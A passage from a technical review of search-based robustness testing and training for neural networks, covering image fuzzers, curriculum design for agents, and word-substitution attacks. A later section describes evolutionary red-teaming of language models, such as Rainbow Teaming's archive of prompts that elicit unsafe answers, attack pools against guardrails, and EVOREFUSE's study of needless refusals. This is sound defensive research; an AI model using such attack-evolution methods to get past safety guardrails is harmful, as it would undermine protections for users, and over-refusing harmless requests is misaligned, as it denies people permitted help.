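The inner product estimates how much the loss would rise on moving from $x'$ to $x$. If even the best move would gain nothing, $c$ is zero and the test case is probably at a peak. When each pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$, the formula becomes

$$c(x')=\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla L(x')\rVert_1-\langle x'-x_0,\ \nabla L(x')\rangle$$

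Many testing tools limit the overall Euclidean length of the change instead. For that case RobOT uses

$$c(x')=\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla L(x')\rVert_2$$

This appears to be a mistake, because it leaves out the second term. The derivation centres the allowed set on the test case instead of the seed. Suppose an image has two pixels, the loss is linear with slopes 3 and 4, and $\epsilon$ is 5. The allowed change that raises the loss most is (3, 4). The correct value there is $25-25=0$, but RobOT's formula gives 25, the same as for the unchanged seed. The formula measures how steep the loss is. A low value can indicate either a peak or a flat area with a moderate loss, and a test case at the edge of the allowed set can have the highest loss and still get a high value.

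RobOT has two strategies for selecting test cases. BE-ST takes equal numbers of the highest-valued and lowest-valued cases. KM-ST divides the range of values into sections and draws the same number of cases at random from each. Since both also include cases with higher values, the error in the formula may do less harm than if RobOT took only the lowest-valued cases.

The comparison method, DeepGini, favours images the network is uncertain about. It scores each image as one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. With two classes at 50 per cent each, the score is 0.5. If the network instead gives 99 per cent to the wrong class, the score is only 0.02, although the loss is about 4.6. DeepGini therefore tends to pass over confident errors, which matter most in worst-case training.

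In the headline result, RobOT raised robustness by 67.02 per cent, an improvement 50.65 per cent larger than DeepGini's. The second figure is relative, which implies that DeepGini's improvement was about 44 per cent rather than 16. Wang, Chen and colleagues measured robustness as accuracy on 20,000 attacked images, half from PGD and half from FGSM, a one-step gradient attack.

They also compared RobOT's own fuzzer with ADAPT, a coverage-guided tool. ADAPT's genetic algorithm evolves lists of weights for scoring neurons, not the images themselves. The tool then changes an image to affect the ten neurons with the highest scores. The next table gives the results after 20 minutes of fuzzing, with the gain in accuracy on attacked images in percentage points.

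| Images | Failures found, RobOT | Failures found, ADAPT | Gain, RobOT | Gain, ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 7,226 | 8,943 | 68.02 | 54.38 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 18,527 | 21,872 | 69.03 | 27.24 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 24,864 | 33,692 | 39.99 | 34.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,050 | 6,947 | 27.36 | 20.54 |

RobOT found fewer failures on every collection, but retraining on them improved robustness more, so a count of failures is a poor measure of a fuzzer meant for retraining. The test favours RobOT, though, because RobOT follows gradients, as do both attacks used to measure robustness. The source of the failures matters. Wang, Chen and colleagues retrained networks on images from the two attacks, and these networks were 19 to 26 points less accurate on failures from three coverage-guided tools than on attacked images.

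RobOT's experiments also lack a comparison with random selection. Wang, Wei and colleagues later made one, drawing test cases from the same pool and retraining in the same way. KM-ST and random selection improved robustness by similar amounts, and random selection did better than DeepGini by very roughly 20 to 30 per cent. Much of RobOT's advantage over DeepGini may therefore come from DeepGini's weakness.

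### Sharing successful changes between images

Unlike RobOT and DeepHunter, Clover, the fuzzer of Wang, Wei and colleagues, uses information from one starting image when it mutates another. It first scores each failure by contextual confidence, the average probability that the network assigns to the same wrong label across slightly altered copies of the failure. If the probabilities for three copies are 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70, the score is 0.57. A high score means that the network makes the same error throughout a small neighbourhood, so training on that failure might correct many similar ones.

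To find a new failure for an image $x$, Clover proceeds as follows:

1. Take the test case of $x$ with the highest score so far.
2. Find other images with the same correct label whose best test cases the network gives the same wrong label.
3. For each such image $y$, subtract $y$ from its best test case, which leaves the change that worked.
4. Add this change to the best test case of $x$, then adjust the result along the gradient.
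5. Keep the result if its score is higher, and continue with the next image until the budget for $x$ runs out.

For example, if a pattern of pixel changes makes the network misread one stop sign as a speed limit sign, Clover tries the same pattern on other stop signs that it has also made the network misread that way.

Retraining on Clover's failures improved robustness by 48 to 100 per cent more than retraining on RobOT's, and by 67 to 129 per cent more than retraining on ADAPT's. Clover still did better than RobOT when it used RobOT's first-order loss instead of contextual confidence, so the search procedure accounts for part of the improvement. Contextual confidence alone brought a smaller gain, improving robustness by 11 to 18 per cent more than random selection when every scoring rule chose from the same fixed pool.

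Clover's lead over RobOT was even larger on networks that had already been adversarially trained, where Clover found 9.2 times as many failures. RobOT tries only a few steps per image, and on a robust network those are often too few to change the label. A fuzzer that works well on an ordinary network may therefore find too few failures to help much in a second round of retraining.

Transformation vectors would be easier to share between images than pixel changes, because a 20-degree rotation is the same for every image, whereas a pattern of pixels has to line up with the object. Sensei could give an image one vector that was recently hard for another image of the same class, which would take one forward pass. The vector might also restore a value that the population had lost.

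### The dispute over neuron coverage

A test can't reveal a bug in a line of code that it never runs, so testers try to make their tests run every line. Supporters of neuron coverage apply the same reasoning to networks, where a neuron that stays inactive throughout testing may have learned something wrong that no test has exposed. Coverage also needs no labels, and it rewards variety, while a search for high loss may keep finding the same kind of failure.

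A line of code usually does a specific task, whereas a network's answer depends on many neurons together, and almost the same neurons may be active for a right and a wrong answer. High neuron coverage is therefore weak evidence that the network's answers are correct.

Li and colleagues made a similar objection in 2019, in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. They found that adversarial examples are nearly everywhere in the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural images are sparse there. A coverage-guided tool may therefore find many failures because it searches for them, not because it reaches high coverage.

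In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues tested coverage more directly by adding a term to existing gradient attacks that rewards higher neuron coverage. Test suites with higher coverage revealed fewer failures, looked less natural and pushed the network's answers towards particular classes. This is stronger evidence than a weak correlation because the researchers raised coverage deliberately. However, they tested attacks on pixels, and coverage might work better as a guide to rotations or changes in lighting.

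Vekariya and colleagues give more recent evidence from a comparison of seven criteria. Three count neuron activations, and four measure how unusual an image's internal representation is. The simplest of these four, latent space class dispersion (LSCD), is the distance between the image's representation and the average representation of its class. The mutations included fog, rain, blur and changes in brightness and contrast, without strict limits on pixel changes. After 15,000 iterations of fuzzing, they retrained each network only on the failures found using one criterion, then tested it on failures found using other criteria. The table averages the results over all the criteria.

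| Images | Accuracy on failures before | Accuracy on failures after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.66 | 89.44 | 86.78 |
| House numbers | 7.12 | 68.63 | 61.51 |
| Traffic signs | 1.13 | 77.94 | 76.81 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.39 | 85.44 | 85.05 |

The gains were very large and differed only modestly between criteria. But accuracy started near zero by construction, because an image entered the suite only if the original network got it wrong. Fuzzing also started from the same photographs for every criterion, so the test images were mostly new alterations of photographs on which the network had just trained. The results don't show how it would handle altered versions of unfamiliar photographs.

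The fuzzer started from test-set photographs, which also weakens the check on ordinary accuracy. Average accuracy on the original test images hardly changed, but retraining on altered copies of these images would help the network remember their labels. On CIFAR-100, ordinary accuracy rose by over 3 points. Memorising can't directly explain that rise, because the fuzzer started only from images the network already classified correctly, so the gain must come from images it had originally misclassified. However, the failures came from about 7,400 photographs outside the training set, and that much new labelled data might have helped without any fuzzing.

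Similar gains under all seven criteria don't show that coverage guidance is useful, because the comparison didn't include a fuzzer without guidance. Such a fuzzer would use the same photographs and mutations, keep mutated images at random and save whatever the network misclassified. If it produced the same gain, the mutations and the test for misclassification would explain the results without coverage. We would expect similar gains if coverage guidance had no effect, but also if all seven criteria were equally useful.

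The coverage figures support the first explanation. Fuzzing for neuron coverage should raise neuron coverage, yet on all four collections its failures covered the smallest or second-smallest share of neurons. On CIFAR-100 they covered 63.10 per cent, while failures from fuzzing for LSCD covered 66.21 per cent. The LSCD failures also had higher k-multisection coverage than the failures from fuzzing for k-multisection coverage, at 79.83 against 75.83 per cent. These criteria evidently do little to steer the search towards their own targets. One reason may be that ordinary images already cover much of what plain neuron coverage measures, so few mutations count as new.

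With LSCD as its guide, the fuzzer keeps a mutated image when it lies further from its class average than its parent did. The search therefore moves towards higher scores, as Sensei's does towards higher loss. Unlike coverage-guided fuzzing, it doesn't need to record which regions earlier images covered, and this made it about nine times faster than fuzzing with neuron coverage. An LSCD run took 128 minutes on average, while a run with k-multisection coverage took more than two days.

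The choice of starting images mattered much more than the choice of criterion. On CIFAR-100, retraining on the failures from TensorFuzz's selection rule gained about 24 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 42.77 points, while Vekariya and colleagues' rule gained 84 points. TensorFuzz's failures came from only a tenth of the photographs. Variety matters in retraining, and here it came from using more photographs, which a simple limit on repeated mutation can ensure.

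Gao and colleagues also tested neuron coverage as Sensei's fitness function, in place of loss. The table gives the average robust accuracy with three transformations.

| Images | Loss as fitness | Neuron coverage as fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 88.18 | 85.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.67 | 79.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.70 | 69.90 |
| Faces | 81.75 | 81.40 |
| House numbers | 80.20 | 80.43 |

Loss was slightly better than neuron coverage on four of the five collections, and using coverage increased training time by 50 per cent. There is little reason to compute coverage when the loss is available from the same forward pass.

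Sensei still did better with neuron coverage as its fitness measure than critics of coverage might expect. Ordinary random augmentation, which averaged 57.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, is close to a control, because Sensei's variants would be roughly as random if it chose survivors at random. With coverage as fitness, Sensei reached 69.90 per cent, so coverage does seem to carry useful information about individual variants. It may do so by favouring strong transformations, which activate unusual neurons and also tend to have a high loss. Comparing coverage and loss on the same variants would test this. If the two were only weakly related, Sensei's success would depend less on finding the highest loss than its design implies.

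### Sensei against retraining

Gao and colleagues also compared search during training with test-and-retrain. They trained each network on the original images, then generated as many variants of each image as Sensei would have tried over a training run (1,000, for example, if a run had 100 epochs with ten candidates per epoch). From these they chose the variant with the highest loss, added it to the training data and trained for five more epochs. The table also includes averages for random augmentation, calculated from their results for individual networks.

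| Images | Random augmentation | Retraining | Sensei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 73.3 | 78.26 | 88.18 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 63.0 | 68.24 | 79.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 43.72 | 70.70 |
| Faces | 71.6 | 70.21 | 81.75 |
| House numbers | 65.6 | 68.30 | 80.20 |

Sensei led retraining by about 10 to 12 points on four datasets and by 27 on CIFAR-10. The comparison is fair in that both methods examined the same number of variants, but it otherwise puts retraining at a serious disadvantage. The CIFAR-10 run that Gao and colleagues plot lasts 200 epochs, so Sensei would train on variants for 199 epochs and retraining for five. RobOT's developers retrained for ten epochs, or 40 on CIFAR-10, the dataset where five-epoch retraining did worst in this comparison.

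Retraining also wasted most of its search, because it kept only one of perhaps 1,000 variants of each image and showed the network that same variant in all five epochs. A network can learn one rotated copy without learning to handle other angles. Keeping the ten hardest variants and using a different one in each epoch would have required no further search. The hardest of 1,000 variants is also the one most likely to no longer match its label. The main safeguard of test-and-retrain is that people can inspect the failures before retraining, and the experiment didn't use it.

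Random augmentation helps to separate these effects. It does no search, yet it beat retraining by almost 14 points on CIFAR-10, presumably because it showed the network new variants throughout training. On three other datasets, only five epochs of retraining beat a full run of random augmentation, which suggests that longer retraining could have closed part of the gap.

Most of Sensei's 27-point lead over retraining on CIFAR-10 is achievable without a genetic algorithm. Worst-of-10, which also searches in every epoch but carries nothing over to the next, averaged 65.83 per cent, about 22 points above retraining.

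A fairer experiment would give both methods the same number of epochs on variants, keep several failures per image and search again after each round of retraining, as RobOT does. With a search every 20 epochs, a run of 200 epochs would have ten rounds, and people could still inspect a sample of failures between rounds. Shorter rounds would keep the failures closer to the network's current weaknesses but leave less time for inspection. If each round lasted one epoch and used a new random search, test-and-retrain would be the same as worst-of-k.

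## Text and simulated environments, where gradients are hard to use

Sentences and mazes are built from discrete choices, such as which word to use or where to put a wall, while a gradient describes the effect of small continuous changes, such as rotating a photograph by half a degree. In a simulator, the outcome of a run also often depends on hundreds of steps of ordinary program code that gives no gradient. Random sampling still works in principle, but few random mazes or word swaps make a useful test. The case for evolutionary search is strongest here because it needs only a way to alter a candidate and a way to score it.

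### Evolving the levels on which an agent trains

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. A level is one version of that environment, such as a maze with particular walls and a particular goal. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents ACCEL, a method that evolves levels while the agent trains on them.

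Choosing the levels where the agent earns least would favour mazes with no route to the goal. ACCEL therefore scores a level $e$ by its regret, the gap between what the best possible agent would earn and what the current one earns:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,e)=V_e(\pi^*)-V_e(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's current policy (its rule for choosing actions), $\pi^*$ is the best policy for that level, and $V_e$ is the expected reward. If the best policy would earn 0.9 and the current one earns 0.2, the regret is 0.7. In a maze with no route to the goal, both earn nothing, so the regret is zero and a search for high regret avoids such mazes. Searches for hard image variants have no equivalent safeguard against variants that no longer match their label.

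Nobody knows the best policy for most levels, so ACCEL estimates regret with a score called positive value loss. The agent already predicts how much reward it will collect from each position. Positive value loss averages how far the outcome exceeded the prediction at each step of a run, counting shortfalls as zero.

ACCEL keeps high-scoring levels in a replay buffer. Some of the time it draws a new level from a generator, lets the agent try it without learning from it, and stores it if the score is high enough. Otherwise it does the following:

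1. Take a level from the buffer and train the agent on it.
2. Make a few random edits to the level, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the goal.
3. Let the agent try the edited level without learning from it.
4. Score both levels, and keep each in the buffer if its score is high enough.

ACCEL's buffer is a population that lasts throughout training, with estimated regret as its fitness. Sensei keeps a population of variants for each image, but ACCEL uses one shared buffer of several thousand levels because its levels are not copies of labelled originals.

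Edits also accumulate, so a maze can keep getting harder over many generations. Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze through 63 generations. Agents from four stages of training could all solve the version from generation 27, but only the two most experienced did well on the final version. Sensei's variants can't keep getting harder in this way because they always stay within the same ranges of rotation, shift and so on.

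ACCEL also deals better with outdated scores. A parent level can stay in the buffer after an edit, and ACCEL rescores it whenever the agent trains on it again. But the buffer can still lose variety. In a small test with lava obstacles, Parker-Holder and colleagues compared a buffer of 4,000 levels that received no new random levels with one of 10,000 that did. Descendants of just ten starting levels made up a larger share of the best levels in the smaller buffer, and its agent did worse. The test changed both the buffer size and the addition of random levels, so it can't separate their effects, but the result fits the advice from research on changing problems to keep adding random candidates.

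The most important control is Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which keeps the same kind of buffer but fills it only with random levels. The table gives the average success rate on twelve test mazes and the average score of a simulated two-legged walker on six test courses. A walker score of about 300 counts as a full solution.

| Training levels | Mazes solved (%) | Walker score |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 62 | 61.1 |
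| PLR | 71 | 102.5 |
| ACCEL, starting from random levels | 88 | 140.9 |
| ACCEL, starting from easy levels | 90 | 202.8 |

In the mazes, editing accounts for nearly all of ACCEL's lead over PLR. In a separate experiment, after half the usual training, agents had a solve rate of 79 per cent with edited levels and 58 per cent when the same number of new random levels replaced the edits. The image experiments lack this kind of control.

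The walker results are less clear. Starting from easy terrain, which doesn't require evolution, added 62 points. Editing added 38, but scores varied so much between training runs that this gain could be partly luck.

### How well the scores estimate regret

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked the usual estimates of regret in a robot navigation simulator. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. One estimate, positive value loss, gave high scores to many levels the agent had already mastered. Another, MaxMC, which compares the best reward so far with the agent's predictions, rose slightly with the success rate. An agent that trains on high-scoring levels therefore spends much of its time practising what it can already do.

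Their alternative is learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of attempts in which the agent solves the level. Learnability is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90 per cent of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. Their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), typically tries the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 most learnable. It then trains the agent on a mixture of these and new random levels, without mutating any levels.

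Rutherford and colleagues measured robustness by drawing 10,000 random solvable levels and looking at those on which each agent did worst. SFL did better than ACCEL on these levels, both in single-robot navigation and in mazes. On mazes designed by people, most methods performed about equally.

This result seriously challenges evolutionary search, because random sampling with a good score beat evolution with a poor one. It doesn't settle whether mutation helps, since SFL changed both the score and the search. Regret also remains a plausible score, because Rutherford and colleagues got results about as good as SFL's when they used a close approximation of it, the agent's true failure rate on levels known to be solvable.

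Even exact regret can stay high on levels where the agent has nothing left to learn, as Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Suppose the goal lies at the end of one of two identical corridors, and the agent has time to try only one. An agent that knew the level would always succeed, but the current agent can only guess, so its regret can't fall any further. Learnability has the same weakness, because an agent that guesses solves the level half the time, which gives the highest possible learnability score.

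*TRACED* (2025) tries to correct positive value loss by adding a term for the agent's errors in predicting how the environment will change. According to a theorem in the paper, the new regret estimate has a smaller worst-case error if the term is weighted correctly. But the proof treats an upper limit on the missing part of the regret as its actual size. If the missing part lies between 0 and 0.4, adding 0.4 gives an error of 0.4 when the true value is 0, so the worst case is no better than before. The term may still help in practice.

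Work from 2026 is divided. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability because of the findings in *No Regrets*. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, return to regret with a score called Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA). It rests on the inequality

$$\text{Regret}\ \ge\ \max_t\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^t V(s_t)\Big)-V(s_0)$$

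where $s_t$ is the agent's position at step $t$, $V$ is the reward it can expect from there under its current policy, $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and $\gamma$ slightly discounts later rewards. Suppose an agent can expect 0.3 at the start, reaches a position worth 0.8 and then wanders off and fails. If the environment is deterministic, the agent could have reached that position again, so without discounting its regret is at least 0.5. The inequality requires the true values of $V$, and in practice the agent has only estimates. MNA averages a version of this gap over the whole run.

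MNA improved both PLR and ACCEL in ordinary mazes. The differences were larger in mazes with a key and a locked door, where only a few random layouts block the path with the door, forcing the agent to find the key. PLR did extremely poorly there with either of the older scores, but with MNA it was the best of the existing methods. SFL also did poorly, which Mead and colleagues attribute to learnability using only a run's outcome.

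When they enlarged the training mazes from 13 by 13 squares to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, PLR and ACCEL fell well behind a generator that learns to build each maze while the agent explores it. In a large maze, a few random edits rarely make the key necessary, so evolution begins to have the same problem as random sampling. However, training with the generator takes about four times as long.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a different objection to learnability, which is that a solvable level scores zero if the agent has not yet solved it. MNA has the same drawback because it gives a score of zero to any level without a success. This keeps unsolvable levels out of training but also excludes some of the hardest solvable ones.

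### Learning a distribution of hard camera views

Rotating a photograph only moves its pixels, but walking around an object brings other sides into view. A search over camera positions therefore needs a three-dimensional model and a renderer, the program that draws the object from a chosen position. Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, search for a distribution of hard views instead of a single worst one. In symbols, for an object with label $y$, they minimise over the weights $\theta$ the average over objects of

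$$\max_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_\psi}\big[L(\theta,R(v),y)\big]$$

where $v$ is a view, $R(v)$ is the image drawn from it, and $\psi$ describes the distribution $p_\psi$. The distribution is a mixture of several bell-shaped clusters, so it can cover hard views from below and from behind at the same time.

An evolution strategy can find such a distribution without a gradient through the renderer. It draws a sample of views, measures the loss on each and moves the distribution towards those with high losses. For a single cluster with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the update from $n$ views is

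$$\mu\ \leftarrow\ \mu+\frac{\eta}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i\,(v_i-\mu)$$

with step size $\eta$. If the mean camera height is 10 degrees and the sample contains views at 5 degrees with a loss of 0.4 and at 15 degrees with a loss of 1.6, the mean moves up. There is no crossover, and the search carries over the numbers that describe the distribution instead of a list of candidates.

Ruan and colleagues report that training on images from the hard views alongside ordinary ones made several types of classifier more robust to changes of viewpoint. Drawing many views from a cluster also makes it harder for the network to memorise a single view. But a companion paper, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), warns that the distributions can degrade during training until the network overfits to a narrow range of views. Ruan and colleagues also share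 distributions between objects, because views that are hard for one object are often hard for others.

The case against gradients is weaker here than in a maze. Camera angles are continuous and some renderers are neural networks, so a gradient may exist. When one does, evolutionary search is worth using only if it needs less compute or handles a rugged loss better.

### Evolving sentences

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm to replace words with near-synonyms until a network changed its answer. Each mutation has four steps:

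1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours in meaning.
2. Find up to eight such neighbours, and drop any whose meaning is too far from that of the word.
3. Keep the four that fit the surrounding text best, according to a language model.
4. Insert the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

The search starts with 60 altered copies of a text. Copies closer to fooling the network are more likely to become parents, and a child takes each word at random from either parent before it mutates. The best copy carries over unchanged to the next generation. The search stops after 20 generations, and in film reviews it may change at most 20 per cent of the words.

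The population-based search made a network that judged film reviews as positive or negative misclassify 97 per cent of 1,000 reviews. Applying the same mutations one after another, without a population, succeeded on only 52 per cent and changed more words, so the population helped. Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3 per cent of their answers matched the original label, so substituting synonyms usually, but not always, preserves a review's label.

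Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 of the evolved reviews to the 25,000 training reviews and trained a new network from scratch. The new network classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly but was no more robust to the attack. The researchers suggest that the attack's changes are too diverse to learn from examples.

The experiment was too limited to show that. The evolved reviews made up only about 4 per cent of the training data, and all of them were evolved against the old network, whereas the final test evolved new ones against the retrained network. Evolving new reviews in every epoch might have worked better than this single round of retraining. But a successful search took 43.5 seconds on average, so one pass through 25,000 reviews would have taken almost 13 days on the same processor. *TextAttack* (2020), a collection of attacks on language systems, tested only 100 reviews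 per attack because some population-based attacks took more than four days for 1,000.

The quality of the sentences may matter as well, since a high loss was apparently not enough to make an evolved sentence a good training example in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020). The paper introduces MHA, an attack that favours fluent text. Training on MHA's examples lowered the success rate of the genetic attack, but training on the genetic attack's examples did not protect a network against MHA.

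Later researchers made training against word substitutions practical mostly by searching less. Robin Jia and colleagues (2019) developed a faster version of the genetic attack, which *TextAttack* includes. In the same work, they also trained networks without any search, using an upper bound on the loss over all permitted substitutions at once. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, replaced the population with an attack that needs less compute and uses the gradient to decide which words to change first. This works because a network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient shows how sensitive the loss is to each list. The gradient is less exact for discrete words but still useful, which weakens the case for using evolution on text.

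### Archives of diverse prompts

Evolutionary search has had a more lasting role in testing large language models, where it may rewrite a whole request and use only the model's answer as feedback. Many of these methods use quality-diversity search, which looks for the best candidate in each of many categories. The basic algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores candidates in a grid called an archive. It repeatedly alters a stored candidate, finds the cell where the new candidate belongs, and stores it there if the cell is empty or the new candidate is better than the current one.

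Such an archive prevents the loss of variety that can severely limit an ordinary population. In the earlier traffic-sign example, separate cells for positive and negative shifts would have kept the only child with a shift of 3, and later mutations could have built on it. However, an archive for every image would need more candidates than Sensei's ten.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) applies the idea to prompts that lead a model to give unsafe answers. Its archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten types of risk and ten styles of request. In each iteration, one language model rewrites a stored prompt to suit a different cell, preferably one whose current prompt is weak. The model under test answers the new prompt, and a third model compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The cell keeps the prompt that produced the less safe answer.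 Comparing answers avoids the need to score them on a fixed scale, where scores could reach the maximum and stop guiding the search.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92 per cent of the prompts in the archive worked against two Llama models of the time. The search did worse when it ignored stored prompts or when it mutated prompts only within their own cell. Both results support carrying candidates between categories, much as Clover does between images.

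Samvelyan and colleagues then fine-tuned models on prompts from the search. The models became considerably more resistant to unseen attacks and to another round of Rainbow Teaming, without losing general ability or helpfulness. The new round was the harder test because it could target weaknesses that remained after fine-tuning. To show that the archive itself helped, one would have to compare these results with fine-tuning on equally many prompts from a simpler search.

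Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. EVOREFUSE (2025) evolves harmless requests that look harmful and cause such refusals. The paper reports that fine-tuning on these requests reduced needless refusals without a loss of safety. Dong and colleagues' survey also describes Q-DIG, which applies quality-diversity search to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. It evolves varied wordings of a task that make the robot fail, then fine-tunes the robot's policy on them. Keeping an archive of varied wordings suits this problem because people phrase the same request in many ways, and a robot that has learned one awkward phrasing may still fail on another.

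### Updating attacks and models in turn

ACCEL and the search for camera views run alongside training, but Rainbow Teaming, EVOREFUSE and Q-DIG search against a fixed model and fine-tune it afterwards, as in test-and-retrain on images. One likely reason is that searching around every training example in every epoch would be far too slow. Scoring a rotated photograph takes one forward pass, whereas scoring a prompt requires the model to write an answer and often another model to judge it.

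As a compromise, several systems that Dong and colleagues review alternate between evolving attacks and training the defender. ROMANCE (2023) trains a team of agents against a population of attackers, then evolves the attackers against the improved team. Evo-MARL (2025) evolves attack prompts while reinforcement learning trains several language-model agents to resist them. CEMMA evolves attacks that combine text with other media, such as images, and updates the defending model on the successful ones.

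DARWIN (2026) keeps a pool of attack strategies and updates a guardrail that protects the language model from such attacks. Strategies that still work against the current guardrail stay in the pool for further refinement, and new ones become training data for the next version. Unlike Sensei, DARWIN keeps old candidates that are still hard. But if it drops a strategy as soon as one guardrail blocks it, a later guardrail could become vulnerable to that strategy again without anyone noticing. Testing each new version on the attacks from all earlier rounds would reveal this.

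It is still hard to say how much evolution itself adds in these systems. Dong and colleagues note that studies of evolutionary attacks often change the representation, the score and the number of queries along with the search algorithm. They call for controlled comparisons with other searches that use only a model's outputs. In systems that alternate between searching for attacks and updating the defender, one such comparison would replace evolutionary search with random search while keeping the defender, the number of updates and the number of queries the same.

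## Does guided search give more robust models for the same effort?

The argument for Sensei depends on three claims: genetic search finds variants with a higher loss than random sampling does for the same number of forward passes, training on those variants makes a network more robust, and the robustness extends to changes that the search never covered. Sensei's main experiment tests only the outcome, on the same transformations that it used in training, so a good result could leave all three claims unproven.

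### Sensei against worst-of-10

Gao and colleagues trained 15 networks on five image datasets, using both worst-of-10 and Sensei. They set Sensei's population size to ten, so both methods tried ten candidates per image in each epoch. Each result is the mean of five training runs. The table averages robust accuracy over the networks for each dataset.

| Images | Networks | Worst-of-10, three transformations | Sensei, three transformations | Worst-of-10, six transformations | Sensei, six transformations |
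|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 4 | 84.03 | 88.18 | 59.03 | 64.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 75.10 | 79.67 | 61.23 | 68.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 65.83 | 70.70 | 52.70 | 59.65 |
| Faces | 2 | 76.90 | 81.75 | not tested | not tested |
| House numbers | 2 | 75.70 | 80.20 | 70.65 | 77.40 |
| All networks | 15 or 13 | 75.33 | 79.89 | 59.38 | 65.99 |

Sensei did better on every network with both sets of transformations. If the two methods were equally good, Sensei would win all 15 comparisons with three transformations about once in 33,000 tries. Results from networks that share training images aren't fully independent, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. The largest lead was 11.9 points, on a network trained to recognize house numbers, with six transformations.

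Gao and colleagues write that Sensei leads by 1.7 to 6.1 points with three transformations, but their table includes leads of 7.1 points on a house-number network and 7.7 on a face network. Their project page lists the same individual results as the table, so the mistake is probably in the text. The range is correct for the other three collections.

Choosing the worst of ten random draws achieves most of Sensei's improvement over plain random augmentation, without a genetic algorithm. With three transformations, random augmentation averaged 65.75 per cent, worst-of-10 added 9.6 points, and Sensei added another 4.6. With six transformations, random augmentation averaged 43.76 per cent, worst-of-10 added 15.6 points, and Sensei added another 6.6. In both cases, worst-of-10 achieved about 70 per cent of Sensei's gain over random augmentation.

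The choice of network can matter more than the choice of search. One CIFAR-10 network reached 73.3 per cent with plain random augmentation and three transformations, while the other three reached 66 to 68 per cent with Sensei. The first network was one of the smaller ones, at 5 megabytes compared with 279 for the largest. A developer with limited computing time might gain more by trying several networks than by improving the search.

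On the 13 networks tested with both sets of transformations, Sensei's lead over worst-of-10 grew from 4.5 points with three transformations to 6.6 with six. Gao and colleagues conclude from the wider lead with six that Sensei does better in a larger search space. But worst-of-10 also left more failures to correct with six, on 41 per cent of images instead of 25. Sensei had about 18 per cent fewer failures than worst-of-10 with three transformations and 16 per cent fewer with six, so it didn't remove a larger share of them in the larger space.

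The variation between runs seems small enough to trust leads of this size. Gao and colleagues report the lead of Sensei-SA, the version that skips some images, over worst-of-10 as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. On traffic signs, the lead was 2.1 points and d was 6.3, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. On house numbers, the standard deviation was only about 0.1 points.

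Results varied much more between experiments. With Sensei and ten candidates, one Fashion-MNIST network reached 83.6 per cent in the main comparison and 81.2 per cent in the test of population sizes. It reached 78.0 per cent in the test of loss thresholds at a threshold of zero, where Sensei-SA should skip nothing and behave like Sensei. This 5.6-point spread is wider than Sensei's 4.4-point lead over worst-of-10 on the same network. A different number of epochs might explain it. The spread makes comparisons across experiments risky, but it doesn't undermine those within one experiment, provided both methods had the same training schedule.

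### How many candidates each method needs

Gao and colleagues also varied Sensei's population size on three networks. The next table shows those results alongside the worst-of-10 results from the main comparison, all with three transformations.

| Method and candidates per image | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-of-10 | 83.30 | 64.90 | 79.20 |
| Sensei, 3 | 83.21 | 61.68 | 74.98 |
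| Sensei, 5 | 86.10 | 65.73 | 79.31 |
| Sensei, 10 | 88.70 | 67.90 | 81.20 |
| Sensei, 15 | 88.91 | 69.40 | 82.13 |
| Sensei, 20 | 89.40 | 69.68 | 82.82 |
| Sensei, 30 | 89.36 | 70.10 | 83.12 |

With five candidates, Sensei matched or beat worst-of-10 on all three networks while using half as many forward passes for the search. This is the most direct evidence that guided search gives the same robustness for less effort. The Fashion-MNIST result may understate Sensei's performance, since that network did worse in this experiment than in the main comparison.

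Gao and colleagues didn't test worst-of-k with fewer draws, so it is unclear how impressive this saving is. If worst-of-5 is almost as good as worst-of-10, it also halves the search with little loss. Yang and colleagues did find sharply diminishing returns from random sampling when they doubled the draws from ten to twenty. A proper comparison of the two methods' efficiency would plot robust accuracy against the number of candidates for each.

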